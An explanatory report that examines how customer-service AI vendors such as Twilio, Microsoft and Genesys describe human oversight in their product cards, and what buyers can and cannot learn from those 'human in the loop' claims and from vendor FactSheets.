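# AI product cards and human-in-the-loop claims in customer service: what they establish and how to check the rest

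## What AI product cards are and what "human in the loop" can mean

An AI product card is a short structured document in which an AI software company describes one product or feature: its purpose, the models it runs on, its use of data, its known limits and people's role in overseeing it. Companies that sell AI for customer service publish these documents under various names. Twilio, which sells businesses software for calling and messaging the public, calls them AI Nutrition Facts labels, and Microsoft calls them application cards. Genesys, which makes contact-centre software, publishes "AI Product cards" that cover each product's purpose, models, training data, supported languages, performance benchmarks and known limitations.

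The vendor makes and sells the product and writes its card. The deployer is the business, such as a retailer or an airline, that buys the product and uses it to serve the public. The end customer is the person who contacts the deployer for help. Vendors usually call the deployer the "customer", which is easy to misread as the end customer.

Twilio's Conversation Intelligence (classic) transcribes service calls and extracts summaries, sentiment and other details from the transcripts. Twilio's *AI Nutrition Fact Labels* for this product include a field named "Human in the Loop". Twilio has filled it in with "Yes" and explains that the customer (the deployer) views output through the product's API or its Transcript Viewer. A buyer can conclude from this that someone at the deployer is able to look at the output. The entry doesn't specify whether anyone does, for what share of the transcripts,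 or whether they look before another system acts on them. Because an API lets one program collect data from another, a summary retrieved that way may be stored in a database without anyone having read it.

All six labels on the page carry the same explanation, although the features range from transcription to removing personal details from recordings. Leaving a phone number in a recording is a different kind of error from mishearing a word. On two of the six, Twilio adds under a separate heading that the customer is responsible for human review, so the "Yes" seems to describe work left to the customer.

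Twilio's labels mostly address worries about privacy and security, not human involvement. When the company announced them in August 2023, Axios (2023) reported in *"Nutrition labels" aim to boost trust in AI* that these worries were leading some businesses to discourage staff from using new AI features. The entries on data are fairly specific. For example, Twilio states that it trains its own speech model on a deployer's data only if the deployer opts in. Twilio knows whether such entries are true because they describe its own conduct, but the "human in the loop" field describes what the deployer does.

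### From model cards to product cards

The form dates from 2018, when two research groups proposed versions of it within months of each other. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that developers release each trained machine-learning model with a record of one or two pages. The template includes basic details, intended use, test results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper put most emphasis on test results broken down by group and condition, because an average can hide which groups the model gets wrong most often. The sample card for a smile detector showed that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second sample card, for a classifier that scores the toxicity of online comments, listed support for human moderators as an intended use and ruled out fully automated moderation. A human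 role has therefore appeared in these documents from the start as a recommendation to the model's users, but the template has no section for recording whether they followed it.

The other group, at IBM Research, had posted its proposal two months earlier. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed instead to document the finished service that a buyer connects to, which may contain many models. A speech translation service, for instance, may chain together speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. They pointed out that safe components can make an unsafe system, and that the reverse may also hold. They based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in industries such as telecommunications, in which a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard, often voluntarily and based on its own tests. To make the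 record hard to tidy up afterwards, they proposed that a supplier could add test results but never remove any, and that each change to the service would require a new version.

Meta reached a similar view from its own products. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) notes that one image classifier can flag harmful posts in one place and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier leaves out much of what a user would want to know. Meta's pilot system card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), describes the card's purpose as giving an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data. Meta warned that no such card could be definitive, because the systems change constantly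 and many include people as well as software.

Cards for commercial products followed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2022), started with three AI Service Cards, covering face matching, reading identity documents and transcription. Twilio introduced its labels the next year. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the leading AI developers were publishing system cards too. These had no common structure, and some companies published similar material under other names.

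A buyer can therefore receive a good card that describes something other than the product being bought. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, gives an example. When it was written, Google had published a model card for PaLM 2, the language model behind its Bard chatbot, but had not released one for Bard.

### The parts of a customer-service product

Suppose an end customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Routing rules determine whether the message goes to an AI agent (software that answers end customers or acts on their accounts) or a service agent (a human employee). If it goes to the AI agent, the software searches the retailer's knowledge base, finds the article on returns and passes the relevant text to a base model, the large language model underneath the product. Engineers call the search "retrieval" and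 giving the model such material "grounding". The base model drafts a reply. It may also call a tool, a function that does something beyond writing text, such as looking up the order or paying the refund. Further rules may then pass the case to staff, perhaps because the sum is large or the end customer is angry.

Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio, a platform on which businesses build AI agents, defines most of these parts. It also defines connectors, which link an agent to outside systems, and orchestration, the process that plans and coordinates the agent's steps. Among other uses, Microsoft suggests a retailer's agent that answers common questions, tracks orders and processes returns, which is close to the kettle case.

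A customer service product can fail in ways that its base model's test results would not show. The returns article may be two years out of date. The refund tool may have permission to pay any account. A routing rule may miss a complaint, so no service agent ever sees it. The developer that ran the base model's tests is also often a different company from the vendor. Twilio's labels, for example, list models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others.

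Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the same shift. Microsoft writes that people often used to assess risk in relation to one model, its training data and a defined use. With AI agents, it says, risk depends increasingly on how models and tools are combined, what access and permissions they have, and how actions chain together over time.

A product card covers more of this than a model card can, but only the parts the vendor supplies. The deployer writes the returns article, sets many of the permissions and thresholds, and employs the staff. In its Copilot Studio guidance, Microsoft defines an AI system to include the people who use it, the people it affects and the surrounding environment. That definition is sensible, and under it no vendor could document the whole system alone.

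### Six human roles under one phrase

People can enter this arrangement at quite different points.

| Human role | Example in customer service | When the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-send approval | A service agent reads the AI's draft refund email, corrects the amount and presses send | Before the end customer receives anything |
| Escalation | An AI agent handles delivery questions alone and hands over when an end customer asks for a person | Only in conversations that trigger the handover |
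| After-the-fact review | A supervisor reads 200 of last week's 10,000 conversations | After the replies have gone out |
| Writing the instructions and knowledge base | An employee writes the returns article that the AI agent relies on | Before the conversation starts |
| Labelling training data | A contractor tags old transcripts as "billing" or "delivery" so that a model can learn to sort them | While developers are building the model |
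| Doing the task behind an apparently automatic service | A worker in another office types replies that end customers take for a chatbot's | During the conversation, out of sight |

These arrangements protect end customers to different degrees. Only pre-send approval has a person check every reply before the end customer sees it, and that person can still miss an error. The supervisor in the table reads 2% of conversations. If the AI agent misquotes the refund period in 100 of the week's 10,000 conversations, a random 2% sample will include about two of them. That may be enough to get the article corrected, but it doesn't help most of the 100 people who already received the wrong answer. A mistake that occurs in only one conversation has a 98% chance of falling outside the sample.

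The sixth role, in which staff secretly write the replies, raises a different problem. Humans are heavily involved, but the buyer misunderstands what they are buying. Strangers are reading end customers' messages, and meeting higher demand may cost more than it would with software.

Published definitions of "human in the loop" are broad enough to cover every row of the table. Stryker, in *What is human-in-the-loop?*, an IBM explainer, requires only that people take part "at some point in the AI workflow". Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes people giving guidance, correcting errors or making final decisions. Companies closer to customer service emphasise different roles. TELUS Digital's *Human-in-the-loop* starts with people helping to train and test an algorithm, while Front's *Human-in-the-loop AI* accepts involvement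 in either training or operation. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, a glossary entry by the contact-centre AI vendor Teneo, people approve high-stakes actions and review outputs in which the AI has low confidence, and their corrections become training data. By contrast, Stoneridge Software's *Copilot for Customer Service*, a page by a firm that installs Microsoft products, uses the phrase for a workflow in which a representative reviews each draft before it is sent.

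None of these usages is wrong. People who build models commonly use the labelling sense, and a vendor's engineers may fill in the field with that sense in mind while the buyer's operations manager reads it as pre-send approval. In the widest sense, a bare "Yes" is true of every customer-service AI on the market, because somebody wrote the instructions for each one, so a buyer cannot use it to tell one product from another.

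### What a card contributes to accountability

Vendors usually present AI product cards as contributing to trust and accountability. Accountability requires that someone discloses what they do, that someone else can question and check the disclosure, and that consequences can follow if it proves false. NTIA treats disclosure in roughly this way, as an input to accountability.

Suppose a vendor's card stated that a service agent approves every refund. To check this, a buyer would need either the approval records or a test of its own, as well as someone at the vendor who is obliged to answer questions. For the vendor to face consequences if the statement were false, there would have to be a contract term, an interested regulator, or at least a sale it could lose. The card provides only the statement. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity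 of whoever creates it, doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended using other tools alongside cards, including third-party audits.

The market could plausibly supply some of what is missing. Arnold and colleagues expected suppliers who published FactSheets to win buyers' trust and gain an advantage over rivals who did not. They also suggested that a FactSheet could form the basis of a service level agreement, the part of a contract that sets the standard of service a supplier owes. A statement written into a contract has consequences. The argument about competitive advantage is weaker because it depends on buyers being able to compare cards. NTIA found that developers' documents differed too much for meaningful comparison, and that readers could not easily tell whether a developer was hiding something or did not know it.

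It is often unclear whether a person reviews an AI product's output. Twilio's *AI Nutrition Facts for Agent Copilot (public beta)*, which covers a tool that assists customer service agents, says that a human is in the loop by default but that deployers can make the features fully autonomous. Stoneridge Software describes a similar choice in Microsoft's case management agent, and Genesys lets deployers set thresholds and fallback rules. The same product card can therefore apply to a deployer that approves every message and to one that approves none.

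The vendor may be able to see which setting a deployer has chosen, and perhaps whether service agents edit the drafts before sending them. It cannot tell from a click whether the agent read the draft. It also won't normally know how many drafts an hour the deployer's managers expect, or whether anyone took over the weekly sampling when the last supervisor left. A deployer that outsources its contact centre may know little more than this about its contractor.

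In its Copilot Studio card, Microsoft calls responsible AI a commitment it shares with its customers. It tells users to review outputs and automated actions in high-stakes settings, and recommends approval steps for actions such as financial transactions. The advice is sound, and it leaves the work to customers, who have the relevant knowledge. However, a buyer can't use the card as evidence that someone reviews refunds, because it only recommends that the buyer arrange that review.

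## What customer-service vendors' cards say about human oversight

Vendors make four kinds of statement about human oversight. If a retailer's software drafts refund emails, the vendor describes a product capability by saying that a service agent can read each draft before it goes out. It describes a default setting by saying that the product arrives with approval switched on. It gives advice by telling the retailer to have someone check refunds. It reports a measured practice by saying, for instance, that service agents opened 94% of last month's drafts and corrected 6% of them.

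A buyer can sort these statements by asking what would make each one false. A claimed capability is false if the function doesn't exist, but true even if nobody ever uses it. A claimed default is false if the product arrives with the setting off, whatever the retailer does later. Advice can hardly be false, though it may be poor. Only a claim about measured practice would be false if people hadn't done the reviewing.

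### What a buyer can read before signing

Genesys' *Responsible AI* (2025), a web page last changed in March 2026, presents the company's AI product cards as a way for customers to see how it builds and deploys its AI. In a footnote, Genesys limits the cards to direct customers with a current contract and to registered partners. A business still choosing between contact-centre products is usually neither, so it can't open the cards when they would help most. A deployer that buys through a reseller may not count as a direct customer either.

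Genesys doesn't explain the restriction. It could have a decent reason, since competitors can use performance benchmarks and a company may write more frankly for a restricted audience. A prospective buyer can still ask for the relevant card as a condition of going further.

The publicly available text is more general. Genesys writes under "Accountability" that its governance, controls and human oversight safeguards allow organisations to monitor their systems and ensure that they act as intended. This describes a product capability and leaves the monitoring to the deployer. Genesys does not specify there what the safeguards are, or whether they work before or after a reply goes out.

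Genesys also describes how it oversees its own development work, with risk reviews throughout the life of its AI and an Ethical AI Board. The four people quoted under the board's heading are all Genesys executives, responsible for product, research and development, sustainability and privacy. A board like this may well improve the product, but its members are unlikely ever to see a reply to one of the deployer's end customers. A buyer could easily take "oversight throughout the lifecycle" to mean that someone sees those replies.

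Twilio and Microsoft put their documents on the open web, but Microsoft's are spread over several pages, including one card for Copilot Studio as a whole and separate FAQs for individual features. Microsoft has begun to consolidate its documents for other products. In February 2026 it retired the Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, and moved the contents into an application card. Buyers of its customer service software still have to read several documents, which don't all describe the same degree of human involvement.

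### Twilio's Agent Copilot label, field by field

Agent Copilot works alongside service agents in Flex, Twilio's contact-centre application. *Agent Copilot*, Twilio's page of known limitations, revised in August 2026, still lists the product as a public beta. In a notice above the labels, Twilio warns that the beta has no service level agreement and tells deployers not to use it in work subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or PCI, the security standard for card payments. Those warnings probably matter more than anything in the labels to a clinic or a retailer that takes card numbers in chat.

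The current version is undated and consists of two labels. The first covers notes the software writes about a conversation: a summary, the end customer's sentiment, the topics and a disposition code, which records how the contact ended. The second covers replies the software recommends to a service agent during the conversation. In both labels, "customer data" means the data of Twilio's customer, the deployer.

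| Field | Customer highlights and wrap-up notes | Ask Copilot and suggested responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | Generative | Generative, with vector search |
| Base model | OpenAI GPT-4o mini, Google Speech-to-Text | OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| Feature is optional | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy Ladder Level (Twilio's own scale) | Not applicable | 1 |
| Base model trained with customer data | No | No |
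| Customer data shared with model vendor | No, except to generate an output | No |
| Training data anonymised | Not applicable | Not applicable; Twilio trains no model on customer data |
| Data deletion | Yes | Yes |
| Human in the loop | Yes by default, but deployers can make the features fully autonomous | Yes, with no explanation |
| Data retention | 30 days | 7 days |
| Logging and auditing | Yes | Yes; Twilio displays the sources behind an answer |
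| Guardrails | Yes | Yes |
| Input/output consistency | Yes | Yes |

Several of these entries are useful to a deployer's privacy officer, who can learn from them which companies' models process the conversations, that Twilio keeps the notes data for 30 days and the suggested-response data for seven, and that both features are optional for the business.

Even in the data fields, a one-word answer can mislead. Twilio answers "No" to whether it shares customer data with the model vendor, then explains that it does share the data, but only to generate an output. The "No" evidently means "not for training". Twilio gives the same "No" without explanation on its suggested responses label, although OpenAI's models produce those suggestions too. A reader who checks only the one-word answers could conclude that end customers' messages never reach another company's model.

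The oversight field has the same weakness. Twilio explains its "Yes" on the notes label but not on the suggested responses label, even though text from suggested responses is more likely to reach an end customer. A person does seem to stand between the software and the customer, because the software makes its recommendations to a service agent. But a buyer can't tell from the label whether the agent has to open a suggestion before using it or can send it with one click.

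The most helpful detail for a reviewer is in a different field, logging, where Twilio notes that it displays the sources used for an answer. A service agent who can see the returns article beside the suggested reply can quickly check the refund period instead of having to search for it.

Twilio's web page also offers the labels as structured data, in which the field displayed as "Human in the Loop" is named "auditing". The name could be left over from an early draft. It would also fit a field designed to record whether somebody can inspect the results, and most of Twilio's explanations make more sense if "Yes" means that.

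Twilio's *AI Nutrition Facts for Conversation Intelligence* is the label for the newer version of its transcript analysis product, and it lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as a base model. Twilio again answers "Yes" to "Human in the Loop", and explains that customers can review the settings and results through its console and APIs. The older labels state that the customer "views" the output, which is a stronger and less accurate claim than "can review".

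A 2024 copy of Twilio's Agent Copilot label lists GPT-3.5 as the OpenAI model. Twilio has since replaced the model and added a second label for suggested responses, but the explanation of human involvement in the notes is word for word the same. That is fine if the setting hasn't changed, but the entry describes only the setting, not how well review works. A new model makes different mistakes, which a reviewer may find easier or harder to spot.

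### Settings that bring a person in or leave one out

Twilio's setup guide helps explain what "by default, a human is in the loop" might involve for the wrap-up notes. The software generates the notes as soon as a task ends. According to Twilio, an administrator at the deployer can allow service agents to see and edit them. Presumably a feature becomes "fully autonomous" when the administrator withholds that permission and the notes go straight into the record.

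Allowing service agents to edit a summary does not ensure that they review it. A service agent with another call waiting may close the window without reading anything. If the summary records that the end customer with the broken kettle accepted a replacement when she asked for a refund, the next service agent will start with the wrong information. The administrator can also hide the sentiment field from service agents, who could then correct the summary carefully without seeing that the software had marked the end customer as satisfied.

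Microsoft's setup instructions for the Case Management Agent give the most precise definition of "human in the loop" in any of these documents. The agent is the part of Dynamics 365 Customer Service that opens, answers and closes support cases. It has two modes. In "Semi-autonomous (Human-in-the-loop)", the software suggests resolutions and drafts emails, and a customer service representative must review and approve them. In "Fully autonomous", it does the whole job without human intervention. A buyer learns from this who acts, when and with what power, which is much more than a "Yes" would show. The software can presumably enforce the approval, but it can't make the representative read what they approve.

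Microsoft doesn't state in those instructions which mode is the default. The choice also applies separately to resolving a case and following it up. A retailer could require approval for the email that offers a refund, then let the software send the follow-up message and close the case by itself. The retailer could truthfully describe its case handling as human-in-the-loop, but one of its customers whose refund never arrived might find that no person had been involved in closing the case.

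Microsoft lists neither mode for the opening stage, in which the software creates and updates the case record. Elsewhere it describes that work as automatic, with AI predicting what belongs in each field. A service agent who later approves a reply may therefore judge it against a record that the same product filled in from the end customer's email. If the software misread the order number, the draft and the record will contain the same error, and the service agent would have to go back to the original email to notice it.

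To resolve cases with full autonomy, the deployer has to create a dedicated application user (an account under which the software acts) and a shared mailbox. Microsoft lists neither as a requirement for the semi-autonomous mode, so a deployer is unlikely to turn on full autonomy by accident, and someone checking which mode is running can look for the account and mailbox. For follow-up and closure, Microsoft lists the same guided setup for both modes, so the switch to full autonomy is easier to make and harder to spot.

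*Dynamics 365 Customer Service -Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators dated 1 September, announced that software that answers customers' emails from start to finish would become generally available at the end of that month. An administrator sets the level of automation for each line of business, from full autonomy to drafts that a service agent reviews and sends. One deployer may therefore have people approve every email about bills but none about deliveries, so no single answer in a "human in the loop" field could describe that business.

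If the end customer isn't satisfied, or the issue remains unresolved, the software opens a case and passes it to a service agent with the full history. This escalation works best for mistakes that end customers notice. For example, the software might wrongly tell the kettle's owner that the refund period has ended. If she writes back, a person will see the error, but if she believes the software and gives up, the system could count the email as resolved.

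Microsoft's *Responsible AI FAQ for AI Agents (preview)* covers the Case Management Agent and two related tools. One builds a library of "intents", the reasons people get in touch, and the other drafts knowledge articles from the notes, conversations and emails in closed cases. Microsoft says these tools can run in autonomous or supervised mode. It warns that the risk of accidentally exposing information, including personal details, rises when a deployer turns on "autonomous approval", and it asks organisations to monitor the output.

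That warning is candid, and more specific than most statements about oversight because it identifies something that can go wrong when the person is removed. Microsoft doesn't spell out another risk. In its guidance on Copilot, its drafting assistant for service agents, it says that answers depend on accurate and current knowledge articles. If software both writes the articles from old cases and approves them, a service agent's mistake in one conversation could become the returns policy that the software quotes in many later ones. A broad definition of "human in the loop" includes writing the knowledge base, and a deployer can now automate that role too.

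### Advice to review

Much of what Microsoft writes about oversight in the Copilot Studio card is advice. Microsoft lists "Human Oversight Guidance", its recommendation to review high-stakes outputs, as one of the product's safety components, alongside content filters and encryption. It says this practice reduces overreliance and ensures accountability.

Human oversight might protect a deployer, but recommending it helps only if the deployer reads the card, agrees with the advice and finds the staff. Encryption works even if the deployer never opens the card, so listing the two together makes human oversight look like something that comes with the product.

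It is also unclear who should follow the advice. Microsoft addresses many of its recommendations to "end-users". These include defining what the AI agent may do, deciding which events trigger it, adding approval steps and limiting automation to reversible tasks where possible. These are tasks for the people at the deployer who build the AI agent. A service agent usually can't add an approval step, and an end customer certainly can't. The section addressed to deployers is mostly about dashboards that report usage, conversation volume, engagement and the AI agent's performance over time, and Microsoft doesn't list any measure of what reviewers do.

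In the card's paragraph on overreliance, Microsoft explains that people accept wrong outputs mainly because the mistakes can be hard to detect. The next sentence should explain why this is a risk for Copilot Studio in particular, but a copy of the card on a mirror site has only a bracketed instruction to explain the product's limitations. Microsoft may have filled the gap on its own site since then. If it hasn't, buyers are missing an explanation of which errors in this product are hard to detect, the part that would be most useful to a reviewer. The leftover instruction also suggests that the general wording came from a template meant for many products.

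Microsoft is firmer about Copilot in Dynamics 365, which drafts emails and chat replies for service agents. The company writes that the content "isn't intended to be used without human review or supervision", and it tells users always to review results. The intention is fairly clear, although "supervision" could arguably include looking at a dashboard once a day.

Dynamics 365 Customer Service includes both Copilot and the Case Management Agent, and either can write a reply to the kettle's owner. Microsoft intends a person to check Copilot's reply, but it has designed the agent's fully autonomous mode so that nobody needs to check the reply. The two documents don't contradict each other, because they cover different features, but a buyer who has read only the Copilot guidance could believe that a person checks every email.

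According to the same guidance, Microsoft tests changes to its model versions and prompts for quality and harmful content, but does not tell deployers about them because it regards them as incremental and ongoing improvements. This makes the advice to "always review" harder to follow, since staff don't know when the system they are reviewing has changed. Suppose a deployer learns in January that drafts tend to misstate delivery dates, and trains its staff to look for that. If the model changes in March and starts to get the dates right and the refund amounts wrong, the staff will still be checking the dates.

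Microsoft warns against making Copilot's sentiment analysis of customers' emails the sole basis for managing a service agent's performance, and requires human oversight whenever a deployer uses sentiment data in an evaluation. A buyer who searches the document for "human oversight" will find this requirement, but it protects employees and has nothing to do with whether replies are correct.

Another entry covers whether Microsoft has policies that define people's roles and responsibilities when they interact with or monitor AI systems. Microsoft answers "Yes" but doesn't name a role or a responsibility. It describes a development process that considers the people involved and the possible unintended uses, and adds mitigations to the product or its documentation. For more detail, it refers readers to its company-wide transparency report.

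On two labels, Twilio goes a little further than advising human review and makes the customer responsible for it. Both labels are for Voice Intelligence, the earlier name of Conversation Intelligence (classic), and they cover transcription and the removal of personal details.

Taken literally, the duty requires someone to listen to every call to check that the software removed every phone number. A contact centre that takes 1,000 six-minute calls a day would need 100 hours of listening daily, or about a dozen full-time employees. Almost all deployers will check a sample instead, and the label has no guidance on how large it should be.

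### What vendors measure

Microsoft tests these products. For Copilot Studio, it lists four measures of quality: groundedness (whether the source material supports the answer), coherence, fluency and similarity. It lists nine more for safety, including violence, self-harm, attempts to bypass the product's rules and unsafe code. It describes a good result as answers that are accurate, complete and safe, with no decline from earlier versions.

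The Copilot Studio card contains no scores. Microsoft measured groundedness, but the card doesn't give the share of answers that passed, so readers can't compare the product with a rival or with its own previous version. Microsoft ran the tests with the safety components in place, which is reasonable because deployers will use the product that way. It developed and tested Copilot Studio mainly in English, so a retailer serving Spanish speakers should be more cautious.

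Scores would still have measured only the software. If 95% of answers were grounded, a deployer handling 10,000 conversations a week, with one answer in each, could expect about 500 answers a week without proper support. That estimate would be very useful for planning how many reviewers to employ, but it would not show how many of the 500 answers those reviewers would stop.

Microsoft tests its AI Agents in conditions closer to real work, using data from its own support operation and running pilots there. For the tool that identifies why people get in touch, it compares the software's answers with ones people worked out by hand. It assesses drafted articles for quality, relevance and duplication, and checks for leaks of personal information. Using real support records is a strength, although Microsoft's support cases may have little in common with, for example, complaints about kettles. Microsoft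 again gives no figures. People helped evaluate the product by supplying the correct answers, but a deployer can't tell from this who reads the product's replies.

For Copilot in Customer Service, Microsoft measures accuracy, usefulness and "representative trust". Trust is the measure in these documents that most directly concerns the people reviewing the drafts, but an increase is hard to interpret. A service agent who trusts the drafts more may be responding to better drafts or may have stopped checking them, and a vendor would welcome the increase in either case.

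The table sorts the main statements about oversight from the three vendors.

| Vendor and product | Statement about oversight | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Genesys, Genesys Cloud AI | Safeguards allow organisations to monitor their systems | Product capability |
| Twilio, Agent Copilot wrap-up notes | A human is in the loop unless the deployer makes the feature fully autonomous | Default setting |
| Twilio, Agent Copilot suggested responses | "Yes", unexplained, for a feature that recommends replies to service agents | Product capability |
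| Twilio, Conversation Intelligence | Deployers can review settings and results | Product capability |
| Twilio, Voice Intelligence | The deployer is responsible for human review | Advice to the deployer |
| Microsoft, Copilot Studio | Users should review outputs and actions in high-stakes situations | Advice to the deployer |
| Microsoft, Copilot Studio | High-impact actions should have approval steps | Advice to the deployer |
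| Microsoft, AI Agents | The software can run in autonomous or supervised mode | Product capability |
| Microsoft, AI Agents | Users need to review generated intents and articles | Advice to the deployer |
| Microsoft, Case Management Agent | In semi-autonomous mode, a service agent must approve drafts | Product capability |
| Microsoft, Copilot in Customer Service | Content isn't intended for use without human review or supervision | Advice to the deployer |
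| Microsoft, email resolution | An administrator chooses between full autonomy and drafts for review | Product capability |

Six of the twelve statements describe capabilities, five give advice and one describes a default. None includes a count, a rate or a record of what reviewers did, so none reports a measured practice. Some of the other classifications are debatable. Twilio's sentence about responsibility could have its own category, and its default for wrap-up notes is also a capability.

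The cards state only one default, which is surprisingly few, since vendors control their defaults completely and could state them in a few words. Defaults are also a fair guide to what many deployers will do, because busy administrators often leave settings alone.

### The vendors' case

Vendors can fairly reply that the cards were never meant to do this. An article from the business school IMD presents Twilio's label as an explanation for people who aren't AI experts but need to know enough to make a decision. It reports a positive response from customers, especially developers and business leaders just starting to explore Twilio's products. A good reception doesn't show that readers understood the labels, and the "No" about sharing data suggests that some may not have. But before a sales call, a buyer can use the label to find out which base model a feature uses, whether the vendor trains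 on the buyer's data, how long the data stays and whether the feature is optional. Without the label, finding out each of these might have meant emailing the vendor and waiting a week.

Vendors also have a good argument that the deployer should decide how much human review to use. A wrong answer about opening hours causes a wasted trip, whereas one about an insurance claim can cost thousands. The deployer knows which kind of question it gets, what its staff can handle and what its regulator expects. If a vendor required approval for every message, a shop answering questions about opening hours would pay for reviewers it hardly needs, who would probably soon click "approve" without reading. Microsoft describes its cards as partly a guide to the choices application owners can make, and by that standard a list of modes and recommendations is the right content.

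Although this explains why a card can't report what happens at each deployer, vendors also publish little of what they do know. Microsoft, for example, pilots its AI Agents in its own customer service department, where it is both vendor and deployer. It could presumably find out how many drafts its service agents there approved unchanged, edited or rejected. Publishing those numbers wouldn't interfere with other deployers' choices, and it would give them something to compare their own review with.

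Twilio could improve its label, without measuring anything, so that buyers know what to ask next. If its setup guide describes the relevant setting, the label for the wrap-up notes could change from "Human in the Loop: Yes" to "Optional. By default, service agents can see and edit the notes. Nobody has to approve them, and Twilio does not check whether anyone reads them."

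## How much completed vendor disclosures tell a buyer

Twilio, Microsoft and Genesys decide what their own cards cover, whereas buyers write the questions in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments, began in 2023 and now has more than 600 public bodies as members. Its FactSheet contains 23 open questions for vendors about a product's purpose, data, performance, errors, bias and monitoring. The name and much of the approach come from IBM's FactSheet.

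In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how vendors answer by collecting 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and spending about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Some of the products, such as software that detects urban blight, had little to do with customer service. Others were chatbots that answer residents' questions, which is much like customer service.

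Two of the researchers scored the FactSheets' answers on intended use, governance, training data and evaluation, and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, where 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial information and 3 meant specifics. The scores measure how informative an answer was, not whether it was true, so a vendor that invented a detailed test could have scored well.

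### What vendors wrote

Vendors did best at explaining what their products are for. Sixteen of the 39 got the top score on intended use. Clear descriptions help a buyer, but a salesperson would probably have given the same ones.

On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one and seven got the top one. One low-scoring vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without specifying what they showed or where they came from. The vendor of a chatbot for residents did better by naming its source, the webpages its government customers had published. A buyer could at least check whether those pages were up to date.

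Vendors were weakest on performance, where no answer earned the top score. Twenty-one of the 39, a little over half, reported no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. A count elsewhere in the paper puts 22 at the lowest score for evaluation, the same number as for training data.

The vendors that gave numbers rarely explained them. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell whether the test questions resembled real ones, or who decided that an answer was right. If the vendor took its questions from a list of FAQs, the chatbot might do much worse with a customer who has a broken kettle and no receipt. Another vendor reported that its internal chatbot scored 79.5% on a measure of correct and relevant answers, against a target of 90%. This answer is arguably more useful, because the vendor admits to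 a shortfall and a buyer can ask what causes it.

None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available test set, so a buyer couldn't use the FactSheets to compare two products. Some answered the performance question with savings instead. One reported that its product cut the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show how many reports contain mistakes. A contact centre would have the same problem if it asked how accurate an AI agent was and the vendor told it how much shorter its calls would be.

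### "A mandatory human review process"

The FactSheet includes a question about how vendors manage bias. One vendor answered that it uses "a mandatory human review process". It didn't say whether the reviewers are its own staff or the agency's, whether they act before an output takes effect, or whether the software would stop someone from skipping the review. Without these details, a buyer can't tell how much oversight the process provides, even though the word "mandatory" makes it sound stronger than most statements about oversight.

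It is also unclear how human review would deal with bias, because bias is a difference in how a system treats groups of people and a reviewer usually sees one case at a time. Suppose an AI agent refuses refunds twice as often to end customers who write in imperfect English. Each refusal might look reasonable to the service agent who approves it. Someone would have to compare refusal rates across groups to notice the pattern, and "human review" may not include that.

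Such answers are partly due to the form itself. The GovAI Coalition asks whether outputs can "be overwritten by a human", which concerns what the product can do. An earlier version, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a sample answer in which a fictitious company says that a person can overwrite the system's decisions retroactively. That would be true of almost any software that lets people edit its records. Even buyers who wrote their own questions didn't ask how often reviewers change an output.

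Kuehnert and colleagues did not score claims about human review separately, so their study does not show what share of them are this thin. The closest category they scored was governance, where most vendors also got the lowest score. Many left the form's field for responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

### Why vendors hold back

The interviews suggest several reasons, none of which requires bad faith. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of FactSheets, so for many vendors the document is also an advertisement. One interviewee wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Polimorphic, which supplies local governments, has posted its answers on its own website as the *GovAI Coalition Vendor Fact Sheet*. A vendor that expects prospective buyers to read its answers has little reason to open with its error rate. Some buyers also want an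 advertisement. One city employee said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

Vendors also worry that competitors will read their disclosures. In the United States, anyone, including a competitor, can use public records laws to request documents that a company has sent to an agency. Vendors told the researchers that they would withhold their methods, such as how they write prompts or adapt a model, because these were their advantage over rivals. Small firms without legal departments were the most worried.

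This is a good reason to keep a prompt secret. It's a weaker reason to leave out an error rate, which wouldn't help a competitor build anything, although the competitor could use it in sales pitches.

Other gaps are beyond the vendor's control. Many vendors build on a base model from a company such as OpenAI and can't answer the question about training data because they don't know what data that company used. Several interviewees suggested replacing the question with a list of common base models to choose from. But vendors can test their own finished products without OpenAI's help, and can state whether those products ship with approval switched on. Dependence on other companies' models therefore explains the poor scores on training data better than those on evaluation.

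Finally, vendors gain little by answering more precisely. They must submit a completed FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition's review mainly checks that the form is complete. A vague answer passes that check as well as a precise one and carries less risk for the vendor.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields dealing with safety. The researchers counted governance-related keywords in each card and found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts.

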